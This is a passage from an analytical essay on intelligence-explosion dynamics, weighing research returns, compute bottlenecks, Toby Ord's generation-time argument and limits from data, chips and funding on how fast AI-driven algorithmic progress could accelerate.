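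The labour speed-up needed also depends on the Cobb-Douglas assumption (σ = 1). If σ were 0.71, tripling the speed of algorithmic progress would take a labour speed-up of about 22 instead of 9. If σ were 0.5, no labour speed-up would be enough. So if METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, compute is probably not as tight a bottleneck as the most pessimistic column of the earlier table implies.

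Cotra's allowance for used-up ideas may be too small. Suppose algorithms had been tripling in efficiency each year, and research input had to triple each year to keep this up, so that r is 1. After six months at twice the usual pace, algorithms would be about 1.7 times as efficient as on the old trend, and further progress would need 1.7 times the research input. If all the extra input had to come from labour, labour would have to grow by 1.7 squared, or threefold, which raises the necessary labour speed-up from 4 to 12. At three times the usual pace, it would rise from 9 to 81. If r were 2, the necessary speed-ups would be about 7 and 27 instead of 12 and 81. Cotra's figure of 10 therefore fits the lower end of her range much better than the upper end.

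### Whether the acceleration compounds

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, within a year. The acceleration compounds if each gain in capability speeds up research enough to bring the next gain sooner. She thinks it is a reasonable default to expect researchers to keep getting faster as the models improve.

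Faster researchers alone don't make progress compound, though. In the example with r at 1, labour has to triple every six months to keep algorithms improving at twice the old pace. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at 4 times in March and 12 times in October. If those estimates are taken literally, that growth would have roughly held the doubled pace steady. If r were 2, the same growth would have sped progress up further, but polls like these can't show which is happening.

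Kwa estimates that compute is tripling every year, which by itself multiplies research input by about 1.6 annually if compute has an exponent of 0.45. If the supply of chips grew eightfold over two years while the labour speed-up reached 3.5, research input would be about 5.1 times as large. This could sustain very fast progress, but it would not be an explosion driven by software alone.

### Why growth to infinity needs instant feedback

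In the standard growth model, software becomes infinitely efficient at a fixed date if r is above 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this result depends on treating feedback as instantaneous. But researchers have to find an improvement, build it into a model and put that model to work before it can help find the next one. Toby Ord, who wrote the paper, calls this delay the generation time.

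Ord proves that growth reaches an asymptote only if capability can grow without limit and generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions. Computers double in speed after two years, the faster machines produce the next doubling in one year, the next takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take place within four years.

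Rounds of improvement lead to an asymptote only if they shorten fast enough for their total length to stay finite. If rounds take a year, then half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length grows without limit. The same is true if a round has any minimum length, even one second, however large the improvement in each round.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time between model generations could fall to zero. An agent can rewrite the software around a model, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds, but that changes only a small part of what makes a model good at research. Improving a model's pretraining takes months. Todd notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview two months after that.

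Better algorithms can shorten training. If they become three times as efficient, a company can either repeat a 90-day run in 30 days or use the full 90 days to train a better model. In an earlier Forethought paper, Eth and Davidson argue that training runs could keep getting shorter during an intelligence explosion. Ord expects runs to reach a minimum length eventually.

Adding researchers also can't eliminate the time experiments take. Ho and Whitfill point out that even an infinite number of the best AI researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for results and some ideas can only be tried after others have worked.

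### Very fast growth without an asymptote

Growth can be extremely fast even without an asymptote. Suppose that each round doubles a model's capability. The first round takes six months, and each later round takes half as long as the one before, down to a minimum of one month. The first three rounds take ten and a half months. After that, capability doubles every month. This growth is exponential and its rate no longer increases, but it multiplies capability by 4,096 in the following year.

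Growth can keep accelerating even if each generation takes the same amount of time. If each generation takes three months and squares the previous capability score, a score of 2 becomes 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 within a year. This is faster than exponential growth, but the score is finite at every date.

Ord thinks it quite plausible that progress will start at the exponential pace set by human researchers, accelerate as AI shortens each round, settle into a much faster exponential when the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off. He warns that just speeding up today's trend tenfold would be dangerous, because each year would bring a decade of progress. Such a speedup would also count as an intelligence explosion in the sense Chan and colleagues use.

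The difference affects how to read early warning signs. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, under the standard model that pattern would suggest an asymptote was coming. Ord shows that it could continue forever without one. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. These reports would also provide evidence about premise five, since any fall in generation times would show whether waiting still limits research.

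### Data, chips and physical experiments

Better algorithms may not help much without better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering pretraining text probably gives a one-time gain, but companies can more easily expand the tasks they use in later training, and AI can help design them. Other research suggests that most new algorithms let models learn more from the same data. If so, a data shortage is less likely to stop the loop. Data may still limit which abilities improve. Ord notes that training has relied heavily on answers a computer can check, and that progress may stall where no such check exists.

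The supply of chips matters more if software progress needs growing amounts of compute. The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, but electricity, money and local opposition could slow that growth. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Companies also have to pay for chips before they know how much revenue the resulting models will bring in. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that if the company ordered a trillion dollars of compute for 2027 and its revenue arrived a year later than forecast, it would go bankrupt.

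Physical experiments limit AI research much less than they limit drug development, because most AI experiments run entirely on computers. Physical experiments matter more for the hardware that AI runs on. Ord says that developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades, so a software explosion would have to run on chips that existing methods can produce.
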